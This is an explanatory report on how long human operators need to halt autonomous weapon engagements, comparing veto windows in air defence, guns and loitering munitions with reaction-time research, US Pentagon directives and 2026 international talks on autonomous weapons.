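# Human reaction and decision times for halting autonomous weapon engagements

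## What halting an engagement means and how its time is counted

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further orders. Some of these weapons have an operator who watches them and can stop an attack, as a safeguard against attacking the wrong target. The safeguard works only if the operator sees that the attack is wrong, decides to stop it and gets a command to the weapon while the command can still help.

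Psychologists have timed how fast people move, or stop moving, after a signal. Accident investigators have used logs and testimony to work out who knew what at which second. The two sets of figures can be compared only if they are counted the same way, because "reaction time" may mean a finger movement in one study and a whole crew's response in another.

The best-known cases are in air defence. The US Army's Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, and the US Navy's Aegis does the same from ships. Both have been in service since the 1980s, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both can run in an automatic mode, which is meant for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. The operator is therefore responsible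 for stopping the system in the same conditions in which people cannot keep up with it.

### Three control arrangements

With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the attack. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the attack and nobody can stop it. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that entered service in 1979, is an example of the last. Once a crew had anchored and activated it, the mine could detect a submarine, classify it and release a torpedo without further human involvement.

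What separates the first two arrangements is the effect of doing nothing. If the operator in the loop is distracted, confused or asleep, the weapon does not fire. If the operator on the loop is in the same state, it does. A slow approval may cost the defender a chance to shoot down a real missile, but it does not kill anyone by mistake. A slow veto does. (An operator in the loop who approves an attack and then regrets it is in the same race as a supervisor on the loop.)

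Supervisors mostly can't judge targets in advance. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon's attack, so the user who activates it does not know the specific target, time or place. The supervisor can begin to judge a particular aircraft or vehicle only when it appears. Boulanin and colleagues list supervision and the power to intervene among the means of human control, along with limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use. Intervention is under time pressure during an engagement because, unlike those limits, it can't be settled beforehand.

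Sources define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) describes a user who can start or stop the automation as in the loop, and a user who controls only its planning as on the loop. By those definitions, most of the supervisors discussed here would be in the loop. The definitions above follow CNAS because its definitions depend on what happens when the person gives no input.

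Cowen and Williams also use two terms from the study of automation. Under *management by consent*, the machine acts only if the operator approves, while under *management by exception*, it acts after a set delay unless the operator objects. They favour consent because it keeps the operator working on the problem and so counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. But they make an exception when the time available is close to zero, as it may well be with hypersonic weapons, the subject of their essay. Their argument for consent therefore doesn't apply to the fastest engagements, which are also the hardest to veto.

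CNAS notes that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons did not require a human in the loop or on the loop, though it is commonly read as requiring one. The directive instead set up a process in which senior officials approve or reject new uses of autonomy.

### The orders that stop fire

Crews have several words for "stop", and the differences matter most once a missile has left the launcher. The current American definitions are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a list of the short code words that all the US armed services have agreed to use. (ALSSA, the Air Land Sea Space Application Center, writes procedures that the services share.)

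| Order | What the crew does | What happens to a missile in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Stops firing on a designated target, in an emergency | The crew destroys it |
| Cease fire | Stops firing, does not open fire, keeps tracking | It continues to intercept |
| Cease engagement | Stops action against a specified target; in air-to-air combat, also prepares to engage another | It continues to intercept |

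"Hold fire" is the only one of the three orders that applies to a missile already in flight, though it may sound like the mildest to a civilian. An officer who calls "cease fire" a second after launch does nothing to protect the aircraft in that missile's path. "Hold fire" can protect it only if the missile is able to destroy itself on command. Otherwise, the order does no more than the other two.

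The manual has no entry for "break engage." The closest wording is in the entry for "cease engagement," which in air-to-air combat means to break the engagement on one target and prepare for another. When a crew or investigator uses the phrase "break engage," its effect on a missile in flight has to be determined from the particular case.

Two other American code words have similar meanings. "Abort" ends an attack before the weapon is released. "Check fire" immediately pauses direct or indirect fire, and ALSSA lists it for attacks on surface targets and for fighting at sea, but not for surface-to-air fire.

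NATO's terms only partly match the American ones. The alliance's glossary, *AAP-06(2019)* (2019), defines "cease engagement" as an air-defence order to stop the firing sequence against a designated target while missiles already in flight continue to intercept. The American definition treats missiles in flight the same way. The glossary has no entry for "cease fire" or "break engage". NATO keeps a separate list of code words, APP-7, and ALSSA warns that its own manual is not synonymous with that list. The manual puts an asterisk beside each word whose NATO meaning differs, including "hold fire" and "cease engagement" but not "cease fire". ALSSA does not explain how the meanings differ. A multinational crew would benefit from agreeing before any engagement whether "hold fire" requires destroying missiles already in flight.

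All of these orders developed around people firing weapons. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, an American military standard for the symbols on air-defence displays, includes a further status, "engage hold", for air-defence units that can engage automatically. It marks an automatic engagement as on hold and is the closest thing in these documents to a veto in the sense used here. Under the same standard, either an operator or the system itself may impose a hold-fire or cease-fire status on a track (the moving symbol that stands for one detected object), so a halt shown on the screen does not prove that a person acted.

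### The parts of the halt time

The halt time, *T*, starts at the first moment an operator could perceive that an engagement is coming or under way. It ends when the halt takes effect. The count starts when the information reaches the screen or the headphones, even if the operator is looking elsewhere. *T* has six parts:

*T* = noticing + recognising the error + deciding + passing the order + pressing the control + machine delay

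Noticing ends when the operator registers that something has changed. How long this takes depends on where the operator is looking, how many other tracks are on the screen, and whether an alarm sounds.

Recognising the error is a separate step, and it is likely to be slow. A wrong engagement can look exactly like a right one, because the screen shows the classification that led the machine to attack. If the system has mistaken an airliner for a missile, the display shows a missile symbol. The operator needs other evidence to see the mistake, such as a flight schedule, a radio call or an odd speed, and checking it takes time.

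The operator must then decide whether to halt the engagement. An operator who suspects an error may still hesitate, because if the incoming missile is real, a veto could kill the people the weapon protects. Many experiments combine this step with the previous one, measuring a single decision time for judging what a signal means and choosing what to do.

Passing the order takes no time if the person who decides also has a hand on the control. In a crew it may involve two messages, a report to the officer in charge and an order back. Pressing the control is the part closest to what psychologists call reaction time, the time from a signal to the start of a simple, prepared response. Machine delay covers everything after the press, including any confirmation prompt, the signal's passage over a data link, and the time a launcher needs to drop out of its firing sequence.

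The average times for the six parts of a halt add up to the average total, but the times for slow cases do not add up in the same way. If each part has a time that people exceed once in twenty attempts, the sum of those six times is not the total that they exceed once in twenty attempts. The parts can also overlap, as when an operator reaches for the switch while still deciding. An operator who never notices the need to halt has no halt time, so an average over those who did stop the weapon leaves out the people who did worst.

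### The veto window

The veto window, *W*, starts at the same moment as *T*. It ends at the point of no return, after which no command can prevent the weapon's effect. A halt works only if

*T* < *W*

*T* already includes the machine delay, so *W* has to run to the last instant at which a halt could take effect and still prevent the harm. A manufacturer might instead state the last instant at which pressing the button would help. That figure already has the machine delay subtracted, so comparing it with the full *T* counts the delay twice.

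The point of no return depends on the weapon and the order. Under a cease fire or cease engagement order, it comes at launch, because a missile already launched will keep flying. Under a hold fire order, it comes shortly before impact if the missile can destroy itself. When a gun fires a burst, each round has its own point of no return, so a halt mid-burst stops only the rounds that haven't been fired.

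A long flight gives an operator more time to halt an engagement only if the operator can still communicate with the weapon. CNAS describes LOCAAS, an experimental American weapon that could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially if the search was longer or covered a wider area. A data link would have let the weapon request an operator's input during the flight, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Without a link, such a weapon reaches the point of no return when it leaves the aircraft. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS.

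Both *T* and *W* vary from one engagement to the next, so the condition holds only with some probability. If a crew's median halt time equals the window, half of its halts come too late. A veto is dependable only if even the crew's slow halts fit inside *W*.

### A worked example

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a missile battery is running in automatic mode. At second 0, its screen marks an airliner as a target. The battery will launch at second 8, and the missile will reach the airliner at second 20.

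| Part of *T* | What happens | Seconds (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator, busy with another track, sees the new target symbol | 3.0 |
| Recognising the error | The operator compares the track with the civil air routes | 4.0 |
| Deciding | The officer in charge accepts that it is an airliner | 1.5 |
| Passing the order | Report to the officer, order back to the operator | 2.5 |
| Pressing the control | The operator hits the switch | 0.4 |
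| Machine delay | The system carries out the command | 0.6 |
| **Total** | | **12.0** |

If cease fire is the only order available, the point of no return is the launch and *W* is 8 seconds, so the halt takes effect 4 seconds too late. The button press takes only about a thirtieth of the total time, and the halt would still be 3.6 seconds late if the press were instant. Letting the operator act without asking the officer would save the 2.5 seconds of talk and reduce *T* to 9.5 seconds, which is still too long.

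If the same crew had a missile that could destroy itself on command until second 18, *W* would be 18 seconds. A hold-fire order at the same pace would then save the airliner with 6 seconds to spare.

### Cancelling a movement and starting one

A soldier who is squeezing a trigger when a child runs into the line of fire has to cancel a movement already in preparation to spare the child. An operator watching an automatic battery has to start a movement to stop it, because the machine is doing the firing and the operator's hands are still.

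Psychologists use different experiments to study cancelling a movement and starting one. They study cancelling with the stop-signal task, in which people respond to one signal as fast as they can but must hold back if a second signal follows. A cancelled movement can't be timed, so experimenters estimate the stop-signal reaction time from how often people fail to hold back as the second signal comes later and later. They can time the start of a movement directly. The two measurements are not interchangeable, so a study of riflemen ceasing fire does not measure how fast someone vetoes a machine.

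Freezing also has opposite effects, since a shooter who freezes before the trigger breaks does not fire, while a supervisor who freezes lets the attack go ahead.

Halting an engagement can involve starting an action, cancelling one, or both. When an officer orders a gunner to stop, the officer starts an action (speaking) and the gunner cancels one. An operator in the loop whose finger is already moving towards the "approve" button must cancel that movement, even though a machine would do the firing. In experiments on both kinds of response, participants have usually learned beforehand what the signal means, but an operator at a real console has to work out that there is something to stop.

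The evidence therefore covers different parts of *T* and *W*. Laboratory tasks time the start or cancelling of a movement to the millisecond, but make noticing and recognising as easy as possible. Firing-range tests show how long shooters take to stop their own fire, which is evidence about cancelling but only indirectly about a veto. Simulator experiments can time everything from noticing to the press with an automated weapon on the screen, though participants know that nobody will die. Only reconstructed incidents can give both *T* and *W* for the same event with real lives at stake, but the recorded times may be imprecise, and investigators mostly look into engagements that ended badly. Records of trained units show how quickly crews make and pass on decisions to fire, but seldom decisions to stop. Evidence on machine delay and on *W* itself comes from weapon designs and the rules for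 their use.

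## The time for a veto that weapon designs and rules allow

Armed forces gave weapons automatic modes to save time. CNAS traces the American effort to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic attack from the air. SAGE, the computer network that directed US air defence from the late 1950s, at first showed its operators which defences could reach a raid, and the operators ordered the engagement. Later it could send updates directly to the firing units. By the 1980s Patriot and Aegis could run a whole engagement by themselves. A veto puts a person back into that sequence. How many seconds that person gets depends partly on physics and partly on how much defensive time the designer will give up.

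### Automatic modes and the controls that stop them

A crew can override the automatic mode of Patriot or Aegis if the risk of a wrong engagement becomes too high. CNAS adds that both systems can "revert quickly to human control", which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace, but it doesn't give the time in seconds.

Leaving automatic mode for human control prevents the next automatic launch but does not stop a missile already in the air. The change is most useful when made in advance. A crew that knows friendly aircraft are due can leave automatic mode before they arrive, so it does not have to veto a launch under time pressure. The veto window matters when an aircraft arrives unexpectedly.

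Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. A land version protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. Because the gun is a last defence, it fires at short range. Its operator therefore has little time between the appearance of a target and the first round, and a halt after that can only prevent further rounds from being fired.

Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears and then dive on it, offer a different control. The makers of the American Switchblade and the Israeli Harop advertise a wave-off, a command that breaks off the attack and sends the munition back to circling. Their claims establish that the command exists but not how late in the dive it still works, and the veto window depends on that timing.

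Some weapons have no such control. CNAS describes the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It releases 40 small munitions, each of which independently picks out and attacks an armoured vehicle. The Pentagon classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of targets beforehand. If someone notices a bus among the tanks after the weapon is released, they cannot stop the attack.

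### A window worked out in full

The time for a veto in air defence depends on the range at which the radar detects the target, the target's speed, the interceptor's speed, and the minimum range at which an interceptor can still hit the target. The values below are round, physically plausible assumptions. They do not describe the performance of Patriot, Aegis, Phalanx or any other product, and real values would give different times.

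Suppose a battery detects a low-flying missile at 20 km. The missile approaches at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and can't hit anything closer than 2 km. The radar and computer take 4 seconds after detection to put a track on the screen, and the operator has nothing to see until then.

| Step | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
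| The missile flies from 20 km to 2 km | 18,000 m ÷ 300 m/s | 60 |
| Less the interceptor's flight out to 2 km | 2,000 m ÷ 1,000 m/s | −2 |
| Less the wait before the track appears | assumed | −4 |
| **Largest window before launch** | | **54** |

In symbols, with *D* for the detection range, *M* for the minimum intercept range, *v* for the target's speed, *u* for the interceptor's speed and *p* for the wait before the track appears:

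*W* = (*D* − *M*)/*v* − *M*/*u* − *p*

This is the window under a cease-fire order, assuming the battery waits until the last useful moment to launch. The next table repeats the calculation for faster targets and later detection, with everything else unchanged.

| Target speed | Detection at 20 km | Detection at 10 km | Detection at 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 54 s | 21 s | 4 s |
| 600 m/s | 24 s | 7 s | none |
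| 900 m/s | 14 s | 3 s | none |
| 1,500 m/s | 6 s | none | none |

Doubling the missile's speed shortens the window by more than half, because the travel time halves but the interceptor's 2 seconds and the screen's 4 seconds do not change. Halving the detection range shortens it even more, because the defender cannot use the last 2 km in either case. "None" means that the last useful launch comes before the track appears on the screen. A machine might still fire in time in those cases, but no operator could veto the shot.

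The curve of the earth can delay detection by hiding low targets from radar. Radar engineers estimate the horizon in kilometres as about 4.12 × (√*a* + √*b*), where *a* and *b* are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. An antenna 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. Lowering the antenna to 5 metres cuts that distance to about 18 km, and a more powerful transmitter would not increase it. On land, hills and buildings shorten the distance further.

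### When the machine chooses to fire

The 54 seconds are a maximum. If the automatic mode fires as soon as it has a firing solution, say 3 seconds after the track appears, the operator has only those 3 seconds to prevent the shot with a cease-fire order, however slow the target is.

If an interceptor can destroy itself on command, the operator can also stop the engagement while it is in flight. In the example, the interceptor launches 7 seconds after detection, when the target is still 17.9 km away. They approach each other at 1,300 metres per second and meet about 14 seconds later. Added to the 3 seconds before launch, this gives the operator nearly 17 seconds to issue a hold-fire order. With the same battery and the same target, the operator therefore has 3, 17 or 54 seconds, depending on when the battery fires and which order the crew can use.

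Crews have a good reason to fire early, because interceptors miss. Suppose the crew wants time for a second shot and needs 5 seconds to see that the first has failed. Against the 300 m/s missile, this shortens the window before the first launch from 54 to about 45 seconds. Against a 900 m/s target, the second interceptor has to leave within 18 seconds of detection, so the first has to reach the target within 13. The target is then 8.3 km away and the flight takes 8.3 seconds, so the first launch can't come later than 4.7 seconds after detection. The track appears at 4 seconds, which leaves the operator 0.7 seconds to veto the launch.

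If the system mistakes an airliner for a missile, an operator can save the aircraft only by vetoing the shot before the system fires. The system times that shot as if the airliner were a missile, which has to be intercepted before it hits something. The airliner would have flown past, so there was no real deadline for launching.

Under management by exception, designers could fix in advance how long the machine waits for an objection. The defender could wait ten seconds against the slow missile in the example, but the same delay against the one at 900 m/s would rule out a second shot. A delay that grew with the time available would avoid this and give operators the most time on slower tracks. Airliners are slower than any supersonic missile, so this rule would allow more time for a veto where a mistake is worst. It would not help distinguish an airliner from a subsonic cruise missile, which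 flies at about the same speed.

### Guns, drones and loitering munitions

An operator can veto a gun's first round only while the target flies from where its track appears to where the gun opens fire. If those points are 5 km and 2 km from the gun, the operator has 10 seconds against a missile flying at 300 m/s and 5 seconds against one at 600 m/s. After that, a veto can only stop further rounds. A gun that fires 75 rounds a second fires another 37 or 38 for every half-second the operator hesitates.

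The time is similar for a mortar shell if the shell is in the air for 20 seconds, its track appears 6 seconds into the flight and the gun fires 6 seconds before impact. The operator then has 8 seconds to veto, though these values are also assumed. A mortar shell carries no people, so the operator mainly watches for friendly aircraft that the radar has mistaken for a shell or that are crossing the line of fire.

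Small drones are slow, but an operator may still have little time to veto an engagement with one. If a drone flying at 40 metres per second appears at 2 km and the last useful range is 400 metres, the operator has 40 seconds. At 2 km the drone may be only a dot on a camera image, and the operator may need half of that time to learn whose it is. Drones also come in groups, and if ten arrive together and one operator judges them one after another, the operator has 4 seconds for each.

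The window for a wave-off depends on the dive. Suppose a munition dives at 50 metres per second, commits to the attack 600 metres from the target, and needs the last 100 metres to pull away. The operator then has 500 metres of flight, or 10 seconds, in which to stop it, and a half-second video delay reduces this to 9.5 seconds. If the radio link fails at 250 metres, as it may when the munition drops behind a building or a ridge, the window falls to 6.5 seconds. If the target becomes recognisable only at 300 metres, the window is still 9.5 seconds, but the operator can't recognise the target for the first 6 seconds of video.

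### What the American directive requires

In January 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense replaced its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons with a new version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It does not set a veto time in seconds, such as the five-second legal minimum proposed elsewhere.

Its rule on ending engagements requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". This limits how long and how widely a weapon may search for targets, which was the Pentagon's worry about LOCAAS, but it doesn't give the operator a right of veto. A munition that shut itself down after thirty minutes over the wrong valley would comply, even if its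 operator could not interrupt it during that time. The 2012 wording, as CNAS quotes it, mentioned only time, and the 2023 version adds the area and other constraints.

The directive's glossary defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end engagements, including after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The veto must therefore come before damage becomes unacceptable, but the definition sets no time limit and does not specify how much damage is unacceptable. If a battery has mistaken an airliner for a missile, even one hit is clearly unacceptable, so the operator has to stop the engagement before then. If a gun is firing at birds over an empty sea, several bursts may be tolerable. The definition could also be read to cover a weapon whose operators can stop the second wrong engagement but not the first. Under the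 directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing.

The definition describes one class of weapon, and autonomous weapons don't have to belong to it. The directive's general requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. That person can meet the requirement hours before any veto window opens. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports that the service corrects in its *Defense Primer* (2026).

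The directive requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it goes into use. Each time, two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack objects rather than people, in local defence of bases and crewed vehicles or ships, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than the defender can easily handle. The exemption closely fits the automatic modes of air-defence systems. The weapons whose operators have the least time can therefore go without senior review, and supervision by an operator is one of the conditions for the exemption.

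One can argue for the exemption because the targets are mostly missiles and shells, the people the weapon protects may die if it waits, and American forces have run such systems for decades. But the exemption requires that an operator be able to intervene in time to prevent unacceptable damage, and the directive prescribes no test that compares the operator's halt time with the window. In the example above, the operator with 54 seconds and the operator with 0.7 seconds both supervise the battery and have a working switch.

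The remaining requirements apply to exempt weapons too, and some of them are relevant to the halt time. Displays must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by distinguishing the person's actions from the system's. They must also show the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements should help an operator notice and recognise an error sooner. The directive also requires tests under realistic conditions and makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. A maximum halt time would fit among those requirements.

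The directive doesn't apply to mines, so a weapon like CAPTOR falls outside it.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on artificial intelligence in national security. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the Defense Secretary a week later. He praised the directive for, among other things, making sure weapons "allow for termination", and warned that a hurried revision with weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

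In late July, while the update was still pending, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a limited revision of the Pentagon's definitions. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and news coverage up to the start of December mentions no published replacement. The Pentagon may have replaced the 2023 text anyway, because it has changed related guidance without telling the public.

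The US military approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at, in April 2026. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it, and the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The document also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

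A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Under the definitions used here, the operator of a Patriot battery in automatic mode is on the loop, so the statement holds only if such an engagement doesn't count as a critical operational decision or if the official meant newer AI systems. The doctrine's forecast is more informative about time than the official's statement. A change from initiating to monitoring would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop, and a shorter path from sensor to shooter would leave the operator less time to act.

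### The talks in Geneva

States discuss international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has no protocol on autonomous weapons, though the general law of war applies to them. A group of government experts has been drafting a possible text. At the group's March 2026 session, several states pressed for binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over the whole life of a weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

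Later in the year the group reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Press accounts of those elements mention no time limit in seconds, so the text may or may not contain one. The phrase from March is unlikely to lead to one. If the context decides how much control is enough, the supervisor of a gun that shoots down mortar shells would get a different amount of time for a veto than the supervisor of a munition that circles for hours, and someone would still have to work out both times.

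The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which was to decide what to do with the experts' work, ended on 21 November 2026 by giving them a mandate for two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution the month before.

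The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that relays other outlets' reporting, says the chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. It says the members agreed to two years but, because some countries rejected the word "negotiate", committed only to "elaborate" an instrument. A binding protocol with a minimum veto time is therefore unlikely before 2028, and any one of the states that opposed binding rules could block it then.

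### The British debate

Britain was among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian report that Banner and Backbone summarises. Its own policy has called for more human involvement than the American directive does, at least in its wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, quotes two British phrases, neither of which specifies a number of seconds. The defence ministry's Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024 uses "appropriate human oversight", and the ministry's policy on AI says it will achieve "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement".

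In the spring of 2026, British officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Semafor also reports that other NATO countries were debating similar changes, and that in Ukraine AI-guided drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators.

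The official's argument is about speed and about fighting an enemy who accepts fewer limits. It has some force where a delay loses the engagement, but it is weaker for slow or stationary targets such as parked vehicles, where giving a person a few more seconds to choose would often do little harm. In the Ukrainian case, if jamming is the reason for letting the weapon choose, it also blocks the command to stop. A rule that replaced human choice with human supervision would therefore leave the operator of a jammed drone with no veto window.

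## Experiments on how fast people react, stop and cease firing

The shortest veto window calculated above gave the operator 0.7 seconds. A person who is waiting for a light and knows to press a button when it appears can respond in about a third of that time. Experimenters have also timed people who had to choose between responses, cancel a movement they had begun, or stop firing a gun. Most of the people in the shooting experiments were police officers, and the researchers were mainly interested in court cases over police shootings.

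### Simple reactions and choices

The simplest experiment has one signal and one response, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. People take about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, according to *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011), which reviews this research before describing an experiment with police officers. A recognition task adds signals that the participant must ignore. A choice task has several signals, each with its own response, such as a right-hand button for a circle and a left-hand button for a square. Response times are longest in choice tasks. The movement takes about the same time in all three tasks, so the extra time goes into identifying the signal and choosing the response.

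In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick described how response time grows with the number of alternatives. For *n* equally likely signals, each with its own response, Hick's law is usually written as

*RT* = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1)

*RT* is the average response time, *a* is the part that doesn't depend on the choice, and *b* is the time added each time *n* + 1 doubles. The extra 1 allows for the participant's uncertainty about whether a signal has come, and some textbooks leave it out. The table uses invented but realistic values of 100 milliseconds for *a* and 150 milliseconds for *b*.

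| Alternatives (*n*) | log₂(*n* + 1) | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 250 ms |
| 3 | 2 | 400 ms |
| 7 | 3 | 550 ms |
| 15 | 4 | 700 ms |

Going from one alternative to three costs as much time as going from seven to fifteen.

Hick's law has limited relevance to vetoes because a supervisor has only two options, to stop the attack or let it run. With the values above, a choice between two takes about 340 milliseconds. Twenty tracks on a screen count as twenty alternatives under the law only if each one calls for a different response. The law also assumes that the participant can tell the signals apart at a glance and has learned the response to each. When a supervisor is slow, it will mostly be because the screen doesn't make clear whether the attack should be stopped.

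Blair and colleagues list other influences on reaction time. It shortens until the late twenties, lengthens slowly until the fifties and then lengthens faster. Practice and moderate arousal shorten it, while distraction and very high arousal lengthen it. People can also react faster by accepting more errors, so a supervisor ordered to veto quickly will probably stop more attacks that should have gone ahead.

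Moving faster makes up for little of the delay in reacting. Blair and colleagues describe an experiment in which two volunteers faced each other and each had to press a row of three buttons. One volunteer started first, and the other started in response. The one reacting pressed the buttons about 21 milliseconds faster, but took more than 200 milliseconds to begin.

### Cancelling a movement

In a typical stop-signal task, the participant sees an arrow and presses the matching key as fast as possible. On a minority of trials, often a quarter, a tone shortly after the arrow means "don't press". Participants nearly always hold back if the tone comes early, but rarely if it comes late. In many experiments, a computer makes the tone later after each successful stop and earlier after each failure, until the participant succeeds about half the time.

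The estimate of the stopping time rests on a model that Gordon Logan and William Cowan set out in 1984. It treats each stop trial as a race between a "go" process, which starts with the arrow, and a "stop" process, which starts with the tone. The participant presses the key only if the go process finishes first. The model assumes that the two run independently, so the go process takes as long on stop trials as on ordinary ones.

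Suppose a participant takes 500 milliseconds on average to press the key when no tone sounds, and holds back in half the trials where the tone sounds 250 milliseconds after the arrow. The estimate then takes three steps.

1. The presses that escape cancellation are the fast ones, whose go process finished before the stop process did.
2. Half of the presses escape, so the stop process must finish at about the midpoint of the participant's go times, 500 milliseconds after the arrow.
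3. The stop process started with the tone, at 250 milliseconds, so it took 500 − 250 = 250 milliseconds.

This is the stop-signal reaction time. The general formula is

*SSRT* = *G*(*p*) − *d*

where *d* is the delay before the tone, *p* is the share of stop trials on which the participant pressed anyway, and *G*(*p*) is the time within which that same share of ordinary presses is complete. The formula allows a check on the model. If this participant's go times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, a tone at 300 milliseconds should come too late on about 69% of trials. The matching go time is 550 milliseconds, and the estimate is again 250. If different delays gave very different estimates, the experimenter would have reason to doubt the model. The answer is only "about" 250 in any case, because real go times have a long tail of slow responses that pulls the mean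 above the midpoint. With a midpoint of 480 the estimate would be 230.

By this estimate, a soldier squeezing the trigger when a child runs into the line of fire can hold fire only if the child appears at least a quarter of a second before the gun would fire. That is the best case, in which the soldier is already looking at the right spot and has no doubt about what to do.

An experimenter can make the task look more military by replacing the arrows with battlefield images and having participants press one key for an enemy and another for a friend. Go times should rise, because judging a picture takes longer than reading an arrow. The stop-signal reaction time need not rise, because participants are still stopping in response to the same simple tone. It would include the time for judging a scene only if the reason to stop were in the picture itself, for instance if what looked like a rifle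 in a man's hands turned out to be a shovel.

Cancelling times are hard to estimate in sleep-deprived military participants because people who are short of sleep sometimes miss signals altogether, while the simple race model assumes that the stop process always starts. Suppose the participant above still cancels in 250 milliseconds but now misses one tone in five. With the tone at 250 milliseconds, the share of failed stops rises from 50% to 60%, and the formula puts the cancelling time at about 275 milliseconds. Missing one order in five is a serious failure on a firing line, but the estimate shows only a slowing of 25 milliseconds, which would hardly matter there. A study of sleep loss therefore has to separate missed signals from slow cancelling before anyone can apply its result to a gunner.

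### The Tempe study

Stopping a run of shots is harder to picture as a single race, because the finger is repeating a movement. Hudson and Lewinski (2004), in *Lethal Force Encounters*, describe trying to time it directly in the summer of 2003 with more than 100 police officers in Tempe, Arizona. Each officer faced a black box with nine clusters of red, yellow and green lights, and held a Glock training pistol that could not fire but had a sensor that registered 120 trigger positions. Each officer did each of the five experiments five times.

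In the first, the officer pulled the trigger once when a light came on. This took 0.31 seconds on average, 0.25 before the trigger moved and 0.06 to pull it. In the second, the officer fired as rapidly as possible while a light was on and stopped when it went off. On average, the officers took 0.35 seconds to stop pulling the trigger. Hudson and Lewinski add that "a significant number" took over half a second, but they don't give the number.

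The Tempe figure of 0.35 seconds and the 250 milliseconds in the stop-signal example measure different things. The Tempe figure covers the time until the officer stops pulling the trigger, so a pull already under way can add to it. A stop-signal reaction time estimates how long a person takes to cancel a single press.

In 2014, Lewinski, Hudson and Jennifer Dysterheft published a longer account, which covers 102 experienced officers in Arizona and four tests. The Force Science Institute, Lewinski's company, summarised it in Police1's *Can cops really avoid ‘extra’ shots?* The longer account should not count as a replication of the earlier one, because both probably describe the same sessions: the state, the arrangement of lights and the 0.25-second average all match.

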